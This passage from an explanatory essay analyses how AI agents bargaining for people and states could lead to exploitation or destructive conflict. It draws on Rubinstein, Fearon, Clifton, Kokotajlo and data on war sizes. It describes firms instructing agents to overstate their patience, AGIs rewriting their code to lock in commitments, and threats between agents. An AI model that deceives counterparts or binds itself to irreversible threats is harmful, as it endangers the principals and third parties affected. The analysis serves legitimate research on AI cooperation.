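In the second row, both sides have become twice as patient, and the split hasn't changed. In the third row, only the seller has become twice as patient, and the buyer loses $13. Both parties in this model already reason perfectly, so greater capability helps a party only if it reduces what that party loses by waiting, perhaps because a system can run many negotiations at once or a firm no longer has to pay staff to sit through them.

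Liang and Xu's results fit this fairly well. Capability tier accounted for 66% of the variation their experimental conditions explained in how much profit the agents created, but only 8% in how they split it, where stated patience mattered most. Each model was bargaining with a copy of itself, so the 8% shows that capability has little effect on the split when both sides improve together. A gap between them could still be harmful. When GPT-5.2 bargained with GPT-5-mini, it got the larger share, and as the seller it held out nearly half a round longer than GPT-5-mini did in that role.

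Alibaba's models are an exception. When the buyer and seller were equally capable copies of the same model, the buyer's share of the profit rose from 53% with the baseline model to 91% with the flagship. Models also divided the profit more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, buyers received about 40% of the profit, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. If future agents bargain more as theory predicts, an impatient party could lose more than it does now, even against an equally capable opponent.

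A firm can also instruct its agent to act as if the firm were more patient than it is. When delay was moderately costly, seven of the nine models did best as sellers when their instructions overstated their patience. The buyer's agent was told the same inflated figure and had no reason to doubt it. Real counterparts would learn to doubt such claims, and the advantage might disappear if everyone made them.

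### A projection to 2030

The next table combines the three numbers for US online shopping. The values handled come from EMARKETER and Bain, and the loss rates are roughly what weak buyers overpaid for listed and second-hand goods in the experiments. The shares facing a stronger bargainer are invented, so the table is only an illustration. EMARKETER's figure probably includes sales that a person completed, which would make the first row too high.

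| | Value handled | Share facing a stronger counterpart | Share lost per deal | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $20 billion | 10% | 2% | $40 million |
| 2030, low | $300 billion | 10% | 2% | $600 million |
| 2030, high | $500 billion | 50% | 12% | $30 billion |

The low estimate for 2030 is 15 times the loss for 2026, entirely because agents handle more money. The high estimate is 50 times the low one, and most of that difference comes from how many deals are unequal and how much an agent loses in them, the two numbers we know least about.

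Bain's percentages imply total online sales of about $2 trillion, so even $30 billion would be only 1.5% of what Americans spend online. Most of that $30 billion would go to other people instead of being destroyed. On these numbers, exploitation in shopping stays small, but the projection leaves out business contracts and everything governments might delegate to agents.

### Concessions that nobody can reverse

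An average loss of a few per cent is a poor guide to the risk when an agent has the authority to give away something its principal can't get back. Suppose a firm's agent makes 10,000 supply contracts a year worth $10,000 each and overpays by 2%, which costs the firm $2 million. The agent is also authorized to sell the firm's patents, which are worth $500 million. If there is a 1% chance each year that a counterpart talks it into selling them for half their value, the expected annual loss is $2.5 million, more than the loss on all the supply contracts. In most years no such sale would happen, and the agent would look safe from the firm's records.

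Better arithmetic won't necessarily prevent this kind of loss. The value of a permanent right depends on what the world is like decades later, and a counterpart with better forecasts can seek out the assets the agent undervalues. A state's agent might grant a perpetual lease on a port, or accept permanent limits on the state's own AI development in exchange for something that soon becomes worthless. It could do so without making a mistake that an auditor would recognise at the time.

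Such a concession can also weaken the principal in later negotiations. A state that has given up its only deep-water port can no longer wait for better terms when the new owner raises the port's fees. In Rubinstein's model, the state has become the less patient party, so it will get a smaller share of every later deal. We have no evidence on how likely agents are to make such concessions, but a principal could lose anything its agent has authority to sign away, which for a state could be nearly everything.

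### Many small transfers

Exploitation could also become severe without any single large loss, if small transfers keep going to the same people. Suppose two groups each own half of all wealth, and every year the group with weaker agents loses 1% of its remaining wealth to the other. After 50 years, its share falls from 50% to about 30%. At 0.1% a year, it falls only to about 48%. Losses on shopping alone would probably be nearer the lower rate, since most people spend little on negotiable goods compared with their wealth in houses and pensions. Adding losses on wages, rents and loans could bring the rate closer to 1%.

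Wealth might then reinforce itself, because rich parties can afford better agents and can wait longer for a deal. The ability to wait isn't enough by itself to increase inequality. If delay hurts each party in inverse proportion to its wealth, Rubinstein's formula gives a party with 60% of the wealth 60% of each new gain, so its share stays at 60%. Its share grows only if being richer brings a more than proportional advantage. Access to the strongest systems could bring such an advantage, particularly if their owners keep them for their own use instead of selling them.

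Anthropic asks whether differences in agent quality will compound existing economic inequalities, but a one-week market can't show this. If millions of agents run the same model, a tactic that works against one will work against all of them, so their losses may come at the same time. In the worst outcome, a small group would own so much of what others need that nobody could refuse its terms. It could get there through deals that each looked reasonable to the people who lost by them.

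### Safeguards when users cannot see the loss

Limits on an agent's authority work whether or not anyone notices a bad deal. Digiday reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. In the Salesforce survey, 36% of agent users had set up a separate credit card for their agent, and only 9% gave it unrestricted access to their finances. A firm can likewise protect its patents by not authorising its agent to sell them. Limits are therefore a good defence against irreversible concessions as long as principals keep them, but principals might relax them if rivals' agents can close large deals in seconds. A spending cap also doesn't stop an agent from overpaying by 12% on each of a hundred small purchases.

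Human approval is also popular. Meta's shopping agent Muse asked for approval before each purchase when Reuters tested it. In a survey by the identity-management company Okta, also in Digiday, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review. Approval helps when the danger is visible in the type of deal. For example, a minister can see that a lease lasts forever without knowing the best possible price. Approval helps much less with ordinary overpayment, because the person approving doesn't know what price a better agent would have obtained. Liang and Xu recommend that weaker models use an automatic check that a contract is profitable, which catches deals that are worse than no deal but not an unfair split of the profit.

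Competition between sellers can protect a buyer who doesn't notice losses. If the buyer's agent can get the same item elsewhere for $95, the first seller can't charge $100, however well it bargains. This only works if the agent can reach other sellers and compares them. Amazon blocks Muse from its site, and in the Reuters test Muse couldn't search Target's site either. Competition between the companies that supply agents is weaker protection, because users can't leave a provider over losses they don't see. Most consumers in the Salesforce survey said they would abandon an assistant after two or three mistakes. That gives providers a strong reason to prevent wrong orders and unwanted charges, but little reason to make their agents bargain better.

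Courts generally enforce deals that one side regrets. They set contracts aside mainly for reasons such as fraud or coercion, which the loser has to discover and prove. Some sellers are already placing the risk on the user. According to Digiday, Target's new terms treat anything an agent buys for a shopper as authorised by the shopper. States have even less protection, since no court can reliably force one state to return a port to another.

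These safeguards do little to reduce households' gradual losses. Large firms can protect themselves, and Liang and Xu advise them to simulate negotiations between the specific models involved before they delegate. A household can't do that, but a consumer organisation could run the same purchases through several agents and publish the prices each one paid. Users could then choose a provider using information about losses they would never have noticed themselves. Published prices wouldn't help people who can't afford the best agent, or anyone bargaining with a company that keeps its strongest system for itself.

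## How capable agents could still end in destructive conflict

Exploitation is easy to explain, because the counterpart gains whatever the agent gives away. Conflict is more puzzling, because if a fight would destroy value, two capable parties ought to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what could stop rational states from finding one.

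In his simplest example, two parties can either agree on how to divide $100 or go to war over it. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus the $20 cost). Any division that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The same reasoning works for any odds. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A a fraction a of the stake and B a fraction b. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

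**p − a and p + b.**

Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*, and it exists even when one side is likely to win. A state with a 90% chance of victory can ask for about 90% of the stake, and its weaker rival does better by agreeing than by fighting.

The result requires that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the parties can divide the stake finely. It also treats each side as a single decision-maker. Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because other people will suffer the losses, but an AI agent's principal could have the same incentive.

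Clifton asks the same question about AGIs and sorts the causes of conflict into private information, inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, and incompatible commitments. Conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, make all three worse. These causes can lead even agents that reason well and pursue their goals consistently into destructive conflict.

### Private information

*Private information* is what one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. In an example with invented numbers, A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A 20. It would cost B either 40, with probability 0.7, or 10, and only B knows which. A makes a single offer, and B must accept it or fight.

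War is worth 30 to A. It is worth 10 to B if B's costs are high, and 40 if they are low. B accepts any offer at least as good as war, so A's two sensible choices are to offer 10 or 40.

| A's offer to B | Chance of a fight | A's average result | B's average result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 10 | 30% | 72 | 19 | 91 |

The low offer leaves A with 90 if B accepts and 30 if B fights, an average of 72. A therefore does best by making an offer that it knows will lead to war three times in ten. On average, A gains 12 by taking the risk and B loses 21. Fighting destroys the other 9.

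A is the hard agent from the earlier demand game, and its 30% chance of a clash comes from its own choice of offer. It would make the same choice as long as B was more likely than not to have high costs. Fearon proves more generally that when B's costs can take any value in a range and A's own costs are small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

Theory of this kind can't predict which disputes will end in a fight. In the illustration, A makes the same offer every time, and the outcome depends on something A can't see. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

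A can't learn how much B would lose in a war just by asking. If A believed the answer, a B that would lose a lot would claim it would lose little, and get 40 instead of 10. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected bluster and mostly disregarded the warning. According to Fearon, a statement becomes informative only if making it has a consequence that a less determined state would not want to accept. Mobilising troops meets that test, but it also raises the risk of war.

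If B could prove its true costs to A instead of just stating them, A would offer exactly enough for B to accept and there would be no war. When proof is possible, parties often reveal everything, because the strongest want to prove their strength and the others must then do the same or be taken for the weakest. In the illustration, however, B gains nothing from proof. It gets 40 with low costs and 10 with high costs, whether A settles or fights. A gets everything saved by avoiding war, which raises its average from 72 to 81. If proof involves any sacrifice for B, B will therefore keep its costs secret unless A compensates it.

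Proving strength can also expose a weakness that an opponent could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could let its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also learn which of two places is the country's weak point. Without that knowledge, the rival would not risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The country may therefore refuse inspection even though its refusal leads to war.

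Something similar happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan knew more about both armies, but it couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to fight. When both sides expect to win, the bargaining range can disappear. In the $100 example, two parties sure of victory will each insist on at least $80.

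Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks such disagreements are especially likely between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Two AI systems might agree more easily, at least if they had the same data. Fearon suspects that limited reasoning may be a more important cause of disagreements about strength than secrets are. If he is right, better reasoning will prevent some wars, but not the one in the illustration, where both sides agree on the odds of victory and A doesn't know what a war would cost B.

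### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Two parties can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them will later have reason to break any agreement they make. The clearest case is a shift in power. Suppose A and B divide 100 units every year for ten years. If they went to war, the winner would take everything for the remaining years, and each side would lose 20 units by fighting. This year each has an even chance of winning, but from next year A would have a 90% chance.

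If B fights now, it can expect 480, which is half of the 1,000 minus the cost of war. If B waits, A will be able to limit B to what B could then expect from a war, which is 70 over the remaining nine years. Even if A gives up the whole 100 this year, B ends up with only 170, so B attacks. An even split every year would have given each side 500, which is better for both than war, but A can't convince B that A will keep splitting evenly once A is stronger.

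Fearon points out that the declining state in this argument fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. This can happen even if the rising state is neither greedy nor dishonest, because both sides can see that it will have the power to renegotiate and an incentive to do so.

Rapid progress in AI could produce large power shifts. Goldstein argues that AI systems may gain abilities suddenly as developers add data and computing power, or may improve themselves, so neither humans nor AIs could rely on terms agreed today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. The leading state could avoid an attack if it could bind itself to share the gains or to stop at a certain level. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes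 did something similar by letting rivals take territory as compensation. It is harder to see how a state could hand over part of an advantage in AI and prove that it had kept nothing back.

A large advantage from striking first creates the same difficulty even if nothing changes over time. Suppose the stake is worth 100, either side would win it 75% of the time by attacking first, and war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each side then expects 55 from attacking first and won't accept less in peace, but together they would need 110. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

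Parties may also fight over a small concession because making it would weaken them in later bargaining. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and this led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. An agent that never makes such concessions avoids one of the worst kinds of exploitation but risks destructive conflict.

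Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes, such as a holy site, are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Two states could draw lots for the site, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts. But the loser could still fight, so the lottery works only if both sides can bind themselves to accept its result.

### Commitment races

Technology for making binding promises could help when conflict arises because parties can't commit, but it would also let them bind themselves to demands. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that consider only the future consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to whoever has already made a credible commitment. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do.

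His model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. But if each driver throws out the wheel before learning that the other has done so, they crash. Two AI systems could therefore make their commitments years apart and still end up in conflict when they meet.

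DiGiovanni's June 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each agent can restrict how it will later bargain, learn what the other has done, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends when both agents know exactly which bargaining procedure the other has committed to. In the second phase, the procedures produce demands and policies for what to do if the demands clash. If one agent has committed to demanding 50% of what is at stake and the other 70%, both carry out those policies, which may mean war.

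The two states that each demanded 60% made their mistake in the first phase, when each adopted a procedure that could never accept less. Checking the other's demand before committing would have been safer, but an agent that checks is also easier to exploit. If A can see that B has locked in 60%, A's best response is to take 40%, and B knows this. A could stop watching B for a while, so that B gains nothing by committing early. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because B might do the same. Both may then commit without knowing what the other has demanded.

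Good reasoning can still lead to destructive conflict. For example, two states dividing a stake worth 100 must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to commit to demanding 60 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, each gets 50. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit, they fight, and each loses the stake and suffers damage of 100. If q is the chance that the other state commits, committing yields 60(1 − q) − 100q on average, and staying flexible yields 50(1 − q) + 40q. Committing is better if q is below 1/15, or about 6.7%.

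If each state puts the chance that the other will bind itself at 5%, both will bind themselves and war is certain. Each has calculated correctly from a wrong estimate of the other. Game theorists usually assume an *equilibrium*, in which everybody's expectations about the others are correct. In the equilibrium where both states play the same way, each binds itself one time in 15, so they go to war only once in 225 encounters. DiGiovanni drops the equilibrium assumption, and he considers this one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining. That seems right for new systems that meet for the first time, since they have had no chance to correct their estimates. Two copies of the same model might do better, because each could guess that the other was reasoning in the same way.

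Agents can make incompatible demands without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard mathematical definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

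Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of a resource, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50 units. Under Nash's definition, each gets 50. Under the other definition, A gets about 67 and B gets 33, because A's best possible result is twice as good as B's. If each has committed to the definition that favours it, their demands add up to 117, and both could sincerely believe they were only defending themselves.

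Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems could make such a foolish commitment, because the incentive to commit early leads them to do so before they have thought the matter through, when they may be less wise than they later become. He says the rarity of costly fights among people today may not carry over to AGIs, which could alter their own code to make a commitment permanent and may have less reason to worry about their reputations. A schoolchild who gives up lunch money can expect the bully to return, which is a good reason to resist. That reason disappears if an agent expects only one encounter, or if the threatened harm is so large that there may not be another. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

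*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. That would still be valuable, because the two states' demands overlapped by only 20% of the stake.

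DiGiovanni's model includes only two agents at a time, so it leaves out reputation. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Real negotiations would probably combine several causes of conflict. For example, a state that wasn't sure how badly a war would hurt its rival might commit to a high demand in the hope that the rival was weak.

### Preferences that make fighting cheaper

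*Conflict-prone preferences* make an agent less averse to fighting. Clifton's extreme cases are pure spite, where an agent wants only to make another worse off, and unforgivingness, where it would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it didn't choose. He thinks both are quite unlikely. Milder versions matter because they narrow the bargaining range, which makes the other causes of conflict more likely to do harm.

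In Fearon's $100 example, spite quickly narrows the range of splits that both parties prefer to war. Without spite, each prefers any share above $30, so the range is $30–$70. If each party counts every dollar the other gets as a loss of 50 cents to itself, a share of about $43 is only as good to it as war, and the range shrinks to about $43–$57. If each dislikes the other's dollars as much as it likes its own, only an even split remains, and it is no better than war for either of them.

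A taste for risk has a similar effect, because a party that likes gambling may prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon doubts that many national leaders have been this fond of risk, since they would eventually lose their states, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. No comparable process has yet eliminated risk-loving AI agents.

Developers could create spiteful agents without meaning to. If training selects the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by giving up some of its own score to reduce theirs by more. Biologists have described how evolution can favour spite for the same reason. An AI could also pick up such preferences from people. Even an *intent-aligned* system, which tries to do what its overseers want, may misjudge what they want. Clifton gives the example of an AI that learns from human behaviour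 and fails to correct for biases that make people more aggressive than they would endorse on reflection.

### Threats

In a war, each side fights to win something, whereas carrying out a threat usually just costs the threatener. Suppose a threatener gains G if the target gives in and pays K to carry out the threat if it doesn't, and has bound itself to follow through. If the target gives in with probability y, the threat brings in yG − (1 − y)K on average. The threat therefore pays only if

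**y > K / (G + K).**

With a gain of 50 and a loss of 10, the threshold is one in six, or about 17%. The table, also illustrative, shows the outcomes of 100 encounters with different kinds of target.

| Chance that the target gives in | Average gain from threatening | Threats made | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 20 | 100 | 50 |
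| 90% | 44 | 100 | 10 |
| 100% | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Targets that always give in never suffer the threatened harm, but threateners exploit them every time. Targets known never to give in aren't worth threatening. Executed threats occur between these extremes and are most common when targets give in just often enough to make threats worthwhile. An agent that becomes slightly more willing to give in can therefore go from receiving no threats to receiving threats that are mostly carried out.

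In this condition, a threatener considers only what it would have to give up to inflict the harm. The harm to the target matters only because greater harm may make the target more likely to give in. If some future technology let an agent cause enormous suffering while giving up very little, threats to do so could be worth making even against targets that usually refuse.

Refusal protects a target only if the threatener knows about it in advance. Suppose that four targets in five always give in, the fifth never does, and threateners can't tell them apart. Threatening everyone brings in 38 on average, so threateners do it, and the targets that refuse suffer the harm. Their refusal helps other targets by making threats less profitable, but with these numbers threats would stop only if more than five targets in six refused. A threatener may also overestimate how often its targets give in. Or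 the two sides may bind themselves at about the same time, one to punish and the other to refuse, which is a commitment race with a threat in place of a demand.

More credible commitments could make this worse by removing the usual reason to doubt a threat. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly things would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. Clifton warns that greater credibility could encourage parties to commit to threats more often and increase losses overall. In the table, if better verification persuades more targets to take threats seriously and the chance of giving in rises from 10% to 20%, the number of executed threats rises from none to 80. Clifton mentions *surrogate goals* as one possible remedy, in which an AI treats threats against something harmless as seriously as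 threats against what its principal values.

### Whether very capable systems would simply cooperate

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed a more hopeful possibility in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Under what he calls the *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis*, very capable systems will also be extremely good at cooperating. If so, conflict might become rarer as agents improve, and exploitation would be the main danger left.

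Theory gives this hope some support. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player instead submits a computer program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

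DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this idea to private information. Their programs reveal a secret only to a program that has bound itself to an agreed way of using it. The country with the weak point could then open its army to inspection by a rival that had bound itself not to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least what it could expect if the others set out to punish it. Clifton also describes a "value handshake", in which two AGIs jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. That would solve the ten-year problem, because the rising state could no longer go back on its promise.

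The theorem shows only that efficient outcomes are possible. It also allows many wasteful equilibria, and agents would still have to settle on the same efficient one. They would also need to know that the code they were reading was the code their rival would run. A rival could hand over a doctored copy, or hide a more powerful system elsewhere. Perhaps hardware run by a trusted third party could rule this out, but rival states would have to agree on whom to trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that such abilities were beyond the systems of the time, and DiGiovanni's 2026 post still lists tools for verifying commitments among the things AIs might develop.

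Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight even if these methods are possible in principle. One is strategic pressure early on. Building a more transparent successor may take time and resources, so an AGI that stops to do it could fall behind its rivals. This seems most plausible when several AGIs are developing at once. A developer racing to avoid a fatal disadvantage may put off work on transparency, even though everyone would be safer if all developers did it.

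AI agents may also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival's code or design a trustworthy successor. Early AGIs would then be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment. States similarly built nuclear weapons decades before they accepted inspections of one another's arsenals. Verification also requires both parties to have compatible methods and be willing to use them, while an attack requires only one party's skill.

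The last reason is computational. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so much detail that others could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. This is the most speculative of Clifton's reasons, and he applies it mainly to the far future. Approximations that take less computing power might also be good enough. In the illustration with one offer, A doesn't need to know B's exact costs, because it will make the safe offer as long as it knows that B is more likely than not to have low costs.

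Even with perfect transparency and binding promises, agents could still make incompatible commitments, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Conditional commitments could help. For example, two agents might agree in advance to bargain a second time if their demands clash, and a third time if that fails. But both have to adopt this rule before they lock in their demands, and an agent rushing to commit first may not do so.

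The super-cooperative hypothesis therefore describes mature systems more convincingly than the period in which they develop. If that period is short, or if early systems can't do much damage, the obstacles may not matter very much. But mature systems could inherit commitments from less careful predecessors, and those commitments may be irreversible. An AGI may become wise enough to see that its demand for 60% was a mistake, but it will still have to carry out the threat behind that demand if its earlier self left no way to back down.

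## Estimating how likely and how large such conflicts would be

Leaving aside the lost stake, the average loss from conflict is the clash probability times the damage, or qD. More destructive agents have more to lose from each conflict, but they also have more reason to avoid one. If damage grows tenfold while the clash probability falls from 2% to 0.5%, the average loss becomes two and a half times as large. If the probability falls to 0.1%, the loss halves. Average loss therefore grows with destructive power only if

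**the clash probability falls by a smaller factor than the damage rises.**

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, wrote in a 2020 research agenda that losses from failed bargaining "may massively increase" with the capabilities of the actors involved. This is hard to doubt for a single conflict, since systems that control more can destroy more. It is true of average losses only if the condition above also holds, and in some standard models it doesn't.

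One such model is the commitment game, in which two states each decide whether to lock in a demand for 60% of a stake worth 100, and go to war if both do. If war does 100 in damage to each state, then in equilibrium they go to war once in 225 encounters. If it does 1,000 in damage, each state locks in its demand only once in 105 encounters, and war comes once in about 11,000. Making war ten times as destructive therefore lowers the average damage to each state from 0.44 to 0.09 per encounter.

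That result requires both states to judge each other correctly. Suppose instead that one state in a hundred binds itself by mistake, however terrible the war would be. The chance of war then never falls below one in 10,000, and at that floor, average damage rises in proportion to destructive power. So the agenda's claim is most plausible where part of the probability of a clash stays the same however much damage the clash would do.

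### Rescaling the private-information example

In the earlier one-offer example, the prize was worth 100, and war cost A 20 and B either 40 or 10. A did best with a low offer, which led to a fight 30% of the time and destroyed 9 on average. If the prize and all the costs grow in proportion, the parties have no new reason for care. When they all double, for example, A's low offer brings it 144 on average and the safe offer 120, so A takes the same gamble. The chance of a fight stays at 30%, and the average loss rises to 18.

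The result is different if only the costs of fighting grow. The table, again an illustration, keeps the prize at 100 and multiplies both sides' costs. The last column adds a 1% chance that an otherwise peaceful negotiation ends in war by mistake, perhaps because of a false alarm or a software fault.

| Costs of fighting multiplied by | A's best offer to B | Chance of a deliberate fight | Average value destroyed | The same with 1% mistakes |
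|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 9 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 30% | 18 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 0% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 51 |

If fighting destroys twice as much, the loss doubles, because A still prefers to gamble. At about 2.2 times the original level of destruction, A no longer prefers to gamble, and deliberate fighting drops abruptly to zero. A modest increase in destructive power can therefore raise the loss even where a larger increase would reduce it.

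At ten times the original costs, B would rather accept nothing than fight, whichever type of B it is. A therefore takes the whole prize, and B gets nothing, down from an average of 19. Deterrence has replaced frequent small wars with complete exploitation and a small risk of a disaster that neither side chose. At a hundred times the original costs, mistakes alone destroy more than five times as much as deliberate fighting originally did. To bring the average loss back to 9, the two sides would have to cut their error rate from 1% to less than 0.2%.

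A may not be very interested in cutting it. In the bottom row, A receives 79.5 on average even after allowing for accidental wars, more than the 72 it got when wars were mild. B loses 30.5 on average. The party that benefits from deterrence can prefer the more dangerous world, and it may also have the most control over how dangerous the world is.

The example favours A by assuming that B's refusal means war. If the costs were ten times higher, war would leave A with a loss of 150, so B might well refuse and dare A to attack. Neither side wants to fight, and the prize goes to whichever can convince the other that it will fight. High costs therefore don't determine who exploits whom, but they do give both sides a reason to enter a commitment race.

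Threats meet the scaling condition more easily than wars over a prize do, because new technology might increase the harm to the target without increasing what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat.

### The sizes of past wars

States have been acquiring more destructive weapons for centuries, so their wars are the nearest thing we have to data on how the frequency and size of conflicts trade off. In the mid-20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson argued that war sizes follow a *power law*, a pattern with many small events and a few enormous ones. Clauset tested this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Above 7,061 deaths, the probability of a war with x deaths was proportional to x^−α, where α = 1.53 ± 0.07.

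The chance that a war kills *at least* x people falls more slowly, in proportion to x^−0.53, so raising x tenfold makes such wars only about 3.4 times as rare. The scaling condition holds here because frequency falls more slowly than size grows. Wars in each tenfold range of sizes therefore account for about three times as many deaths as those in the range below.

When α is below 2, a power law with no upper limit has an infinite average. Real wars have a limit, because they can't kill more people than exist, and the average depends heavily on where that limit lies. If no war could exceed the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War, Clauset's exponent would imply an average of about 300,000 for wars above his threshold. If the limit were eight billion deaths, the average would be about 5.6 million. Typical wars are a poor guide to either figure. The median war between states killed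 7,900 people in battle, and all 38 such wars since 1946 together killed about a fifth as many as the Second World War.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar result from 565 conflicts over two thousand years, counting civilians as well as soldiers. Their fitted value of about 1.5 measures something different from Clauset's α. It corresponds to an α of about 1.67, which makes a conflict ten times as large about 4.6 times as rare. They then rescaled past deaths to today's population, took the world's population as an upper limit, and estimated what the average death toll would be if the largest conflicts had occurred as often as their fitted distribution predicts. This estimate was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the average of the recorded conflicts, depending on the minimum size they counted. On these figures, simply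 averaging past wars underestimates the true average.

Wars mostly become huge by escalating after they have begun. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares annual battle deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. A conflict was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier in the next year as to become less deadly by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to subside, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. Only 18 conflicts between states lasted long enough to compare, so the second finding is less certain. Still, it suggests that the parties cannot know D before they decide whether to fight, because even a small clash carries a small chance of becoming a vast one.

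The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's estimates of that chance. Once a war has passed 1,000 battle deaths, he estimates a 2% chance that it will be as devastating to combatants as the First World War, and about a 1% chance that it will surpass every international war of the last two centuries. If humanity keeps fighting 50 wars a century, he estimates about a 13% chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. Clauset gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as large as the Second World War, a much lower threshold of about 0.2% of today's population. Extending his curve to 70 million deaths gives roughly 23%. The two estimates are therefore closer than they look, though both assume that the process behind wars hasn't changed.

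### Whether large wars have become rarer

That assumption is disputed. Clauset counted 19 large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. The decline could be due to chance, because a power law produces long quiet periods. When Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying pattern of war never changed, 62% contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. He calculates that the recent lower rate of large wars would have to continue for about another hundred years to be convincing evidence of a change.

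Other statisticians have looked directly for points of change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the whole range of war sizes instead of only the largest and found 1950 to be the most likely turning point. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. These results conflict with Clauset's less than they may seem to, because he says his test can rule out only a dramatic change.

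Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that the usual data hide a decline in war. The Correlates of War list, which Clauset and Braumoeller both used, includes 19th-century wars only between states that Britain or France recognised at the time. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the 19th century look too peaceful. A newer list, Project Mars, covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and shows a sharp drop after 1950 in the rate at which wars begin. This serious objection weakens the case that war has not declined.

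Whether war seems to have declined also depends heavily on whether one counts deaths or deaths per head of population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little evidence of decline in the raw numbers, but the period since the Second World War does look less violent once deaths are adjusted for population. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. In the demand game, raw deaths are closer to the damage D, and deaths per head are closer to the damage-to-stake ratio if the stakes of war grow with population. Someone deciding how an agent should bargain needs the ratio, but comparing the total harm from conflict and exploitation requires both.

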